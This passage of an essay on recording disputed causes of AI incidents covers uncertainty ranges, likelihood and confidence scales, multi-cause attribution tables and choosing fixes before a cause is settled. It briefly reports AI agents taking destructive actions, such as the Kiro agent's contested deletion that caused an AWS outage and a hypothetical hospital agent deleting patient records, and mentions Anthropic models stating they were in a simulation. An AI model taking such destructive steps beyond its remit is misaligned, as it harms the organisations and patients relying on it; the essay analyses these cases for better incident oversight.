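| Possible share of model faults | 40–50% | 10–60% |

Company B appears to have a quarter as many faults, but it contests half of its incidents. The ranges overlap, so nobody can say which company's models fail more often. Disputes can also distort trends over time. If a country becomes more politically polarised and a larger share of incidents is disputed, the number of agreed model faults can fall while the models get worse.

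The total of 100 is also uncertain. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. A database can count the scandal as one incident or count each family's harm separately. If the cause of such a case is disputed, that choice alone could greatly change the share.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. That is sensible for the total amount of harm, but it does not help estimate the share due to each cause, since unreported incidents may have quite different causes from reported ones.

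If a range is too wide to be useful, investigators can narrow it without examining every disputed case. If they picked 10 of the 30 disputed cases at random, examined them fully and found model fault in 6, the possible range would shrink from 35–65% to 41–61%. Because the sample was random, they could also estimate that about 12 of the remaining 20 were model faults, for a total of about 53%. With only ten cases, the estimate would have a wide margin of error, but it would not depend on which cases had attracted the most publicity.

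### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence agencies and climate scientists also have to report conclusions that politicians will fight over, and both have developed standard terms for expressing uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the terms for American intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own set.

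| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |

The scales differ, so an incident record should print the numbers beside the words.

Both systems also separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is how probable a claim is, and confidence is how good the basis for that judgment is. Someone could think it 70% likely that a model was at fault after reading a single anonymous leak, or after studying the complete logs for a month. The judgment based on the leak deserves low confidence, because one more document could overturn it. The IPCC bases its confidence ratings on how strong the evidence is and how far different lines of evidence agree.

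The unclassified summary on the origins of COVID-19 that American intelligence agencies published in August 2021 is a clear example of how to record a politically disputed cause. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, with low confidence, that the first human infection most likely came from natural exposure to an animal. One agency thought, with moderate confidence, that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Three could not choose between the two. The summary also listed evidence that could settle the question, such as clinical samples from the earliest cases. It did not end the argument, and people on each side quoted the agencies they agreed with, but readers could see how weak the evidence was for either answer.

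Researchers have begun to do something similar for AI. *Deviant Machines* (2026) rates confidence about who acted separately from confidence about why. For the Hugging Face break-in, the first rating is high and the second is "medium (contested)". The distinction is also useful for some incidents at Anthropic, which the company described in July 2026 as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this reasoning was biased. What the models did was not in dispute, so a record with two ratings would have needed a change only to the second, instead of a rewrite of a single "cause" field.

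### A record with several causes

A better record would start with the undisputed facts, each with its source, then give every serious explanation its own row. The table shows how this might look for the AWS outage. The ratings are illustrative and follow the scale that US intelligence agencies use.

| Attribution | Evidence for it | What is missing or against it | Rating | What would change the rating |
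| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model fault: Kiro chose a needlessly destructive repair | Employees' accounts to the *Financial Times* | Kiro's log | Likely; low confidence | A log showing that the engineer asked for the deletion |
| Deployment fault: broad permissions and no second reviewer | Amazon's own statement and its later changes | The role's history | Very likely; moderate confidence | Proof that the role was normal and somebody had reviewed the change |
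| User misuse: the engineer got round Kiro's safeguards | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Any sign that the engineer switched this off | Unlikely; low confidence | The approval log |
| Unrelated cause: the outage would have happened anyway | Amazon called AI's involvement a "coincidence", as Engadget reported | Any sign that a person was about to delete the environment | Very unlikely; moderate confidence | A repair plan written before anyone used Kiro |

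More than one row can be true, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%.

The last column is the most important in a political dispute. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to guard against confirmation bias by asking what evidence would change a classification. If editors published their answers, it would be harder for them to change their standard once the evidence arrived, and each party would know which document to demand.

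*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, uses a rule that such records could adopt. Coders must support every label with a word-for-word quotation from the source material, or enter "unknown" if there isn't one. The rule would have caught the mistaken word "unauthorized" in the OECD's AWS entry, unless one of the articles contained the same mistake. Both software and people can apply the rule, so the OECD could use it without slowing down much.

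The editors should also keep old versions and rejected entries. The AI Incident Database's current guide lets editors remove an incident if later reporting no longer supports the claim that AI was involved. This keeps the archive tidy but deletes records of false accusations, which people could use to study how often first reports are wrong. It would be better to mark such entries "AI involvement rejected" and leave them out of the totals.

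Giving every theory a row could make weak theories look respectable, but each row also shows the evidence against the theory. The claim that explosives brought down the Polish president's plane would have had a row for years, along with the laboratory results against it and a low rating. Most newspaper readers saw less information than that. A theory should not get a row if nobody can offer any evidence for it.

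A more serious problem is that the parties would fight over the ratings. The database could print several assessors' ratings side by side, as the intelligence agencies did, instead of negotiating a single one. This takes work, and few incidents need it. The database's editors already use a simpler version, marking a technical cause as "known" or "potential". By 2024 they had done this for 188 of more than 750 incidents, according to Paeth and colleagues. Sidhu and colleagues found that no classification scheme had yet covered the whole database.

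### Choosing a fix without agreeing on the cause

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital has deleted patient records. A critic of the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model was mainly at fault, a 30% chance that an employee misused it, and a 20% chance that something else was the cause. The developer puts these chances at 20%, 60% and 20%.

They are considering two fixes. Retraining the model would cut the risk of another deletion by 80% if the model was at fault, and otherwise do nothing. Tighter permissions would cut it by 60% under either model fault or misuse, because neither a faulty agent nor a careless employee could then delete as much. They would do nothing about an unrelated cause. Multiplying each effect by the chance that it applies gives the expected reduction:

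| | Retraining | Tighter permissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critic | 0.5 × 80% = 40% | (0.5 + 0.3) × 60% = 48% |
| Developer | 0.2 × 80% = 16% | (0.2 + 0.6) × 60% = 48% |

Both sides should choose tighter permissions, and they expect the same benefit from them. They disagree about how to divide 80% between the model and the user, but the permissions work either way, so the disagreement does not affect the choice. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a decision for different reasons and leave the deeper question open.

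The two sides agree only as long as neither thinks model fault is more than three times as likely as misuse. Above that ratio, retraining is the better choice. If the critic's figures were 65%, 15% and 20%, for example, retraining would cut the risk by 52%, compared with 48% for the other fix. The two sides may also disagree about whether to pay for both fixes. If the effects are independent, doing both would cut the risk by 64% on the critic's original figures and by about 54% on the developer's. Adding retraining would thus reduce the risk by a further 16 percentage points on the critic's figures but only about 6 on those of the developer, who would have to pay for it.

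People who are almost certain that the cause was unrelated will not want either fix. Someone who assigns that explanation a 90% probability, and the other two 5% each, expects tighter permissions to cut the risk by only 6%. A government that has publicly denied that its AI system played any role is in this position, whatever its officials privately believe.

Agreement can also fail because a fix looks like an admission of fault. Palantir's changes to Maven after the Minab strike looked that way to one critic. American courts usually disregard such repairs when they judge negligence, but voters and journalists don't have to. An order to tighten permissions could at least state that it implies no finding on cause, and the official who signs it could first get the other party to agree to that sentence.

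Some people want more than a lower risk of recurrence. An opponent of AI in warfare may object to better checks on Maven because those checks would make its use more acceptable, and a bereaved parent may want someone to accept responsibility. Neither has misjudged the probabilities, and no calculation of how much a measure would reduce the risk will satisfy them.

### Two precedents for acting early

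Accident investigators often recommend changes before they have determined a cause. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* lists 131 new recommendations, 14 of them urgent. The board issued two of the urgent ones in March 2025, 41 days into its investigation of the collision near Washington's Reagan airport.

The NTSB had found that a helicopter on the published route could pass as little as 75 feet below an aeroplane landing on runway 33. It had also counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. It called the risk "intolerable" and asked the FAA to keep helicopters off that stretch of the route whenever aeroplanes were using the runway. The transport secretary acted at once, according to the board. The board did not vote on a probable cause until January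 2026.

By then, people had blamed diversity hiring, understaffing, the controller and the helicopter's crew. They could all support closing the route, because a gap of 75 feet is dangerous no matter who makes the mistake. The board had established the danger from radar data and a map alone, without deciding who was at fault.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was more contentious. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA at first insisted that it had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March, three days after the second crash and before investigators had published a final report on either one. By then, satellite tracking and wreckage suggested that the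 two flights had gone wrong in similar ways.

In both crashes, flight-control software had pushed the nose down repeatedly because of a false reading from one sensor. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors and to intervene less forcefully, and the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. In their final report two years later, Ethiopian investigators attributed the bad reading to electrical faults, while the NTSB thought that something, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor. The two never agreed, but the new software protects passengers from a false reading from either cause.

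### The cost of a wrong guess

Acting early can be justified even when the suspected cause is probably not the real one. Suppose a temporary limit on an agent's permissions costs a company $1 million a month. If the suspicion is correct, there is a 10% chance each month of another failure costing $50 million, and the limit would prevent 60% of such failures, saving an average of $3 million a month (0.1 × $50 million × 0.6). The limit is therefore worth its cost if the suspicion has more than a one in three chance of being right. Those odds are far too low to justify publicly blaming the company, and an official who orders the limit should make clear that it is not a finding of blame.

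The threshold for acting is higher when the fix itself does harm. A hospital that switches off a sepsis algorithm because of its false alarms also loses its correct warnings. If the problem was that nurses had too many patients to respond to any alarm, switching off the algorithm could leave patients worse off. Asking a second person to check the alarms for a few weeks would be a safer first step and easier to reverse.

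A wrong guess can also reassure people too much. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots which existing procedure to follow if the nose pitched down. The order relied on crews recognising the problem and dealing with it in time. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a permanent fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the Ethiopian crash happened before the fix was ready. An interim measure that works only if one theory is right should have a much shorter deadline than one that works if any of several theories is right.

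Some fixes destroy the evidence that would show whether they were needed, so a developer should save a copy of the old model, its settings and its logs before retraining it.

Investigators may also become attached to their first recommendation. A board that has closed a route has some reason to find later that the route was part of the cause. Publishing the evidence helps, because outsiders can check whether it supports the final finding. An interim order should have an expiry date and specify what evidence would justify lifting it sooner. Without an expiry date, a restriction that officials adopted on a guess can last for years, because removing it would reopen the argument about who was to blame.
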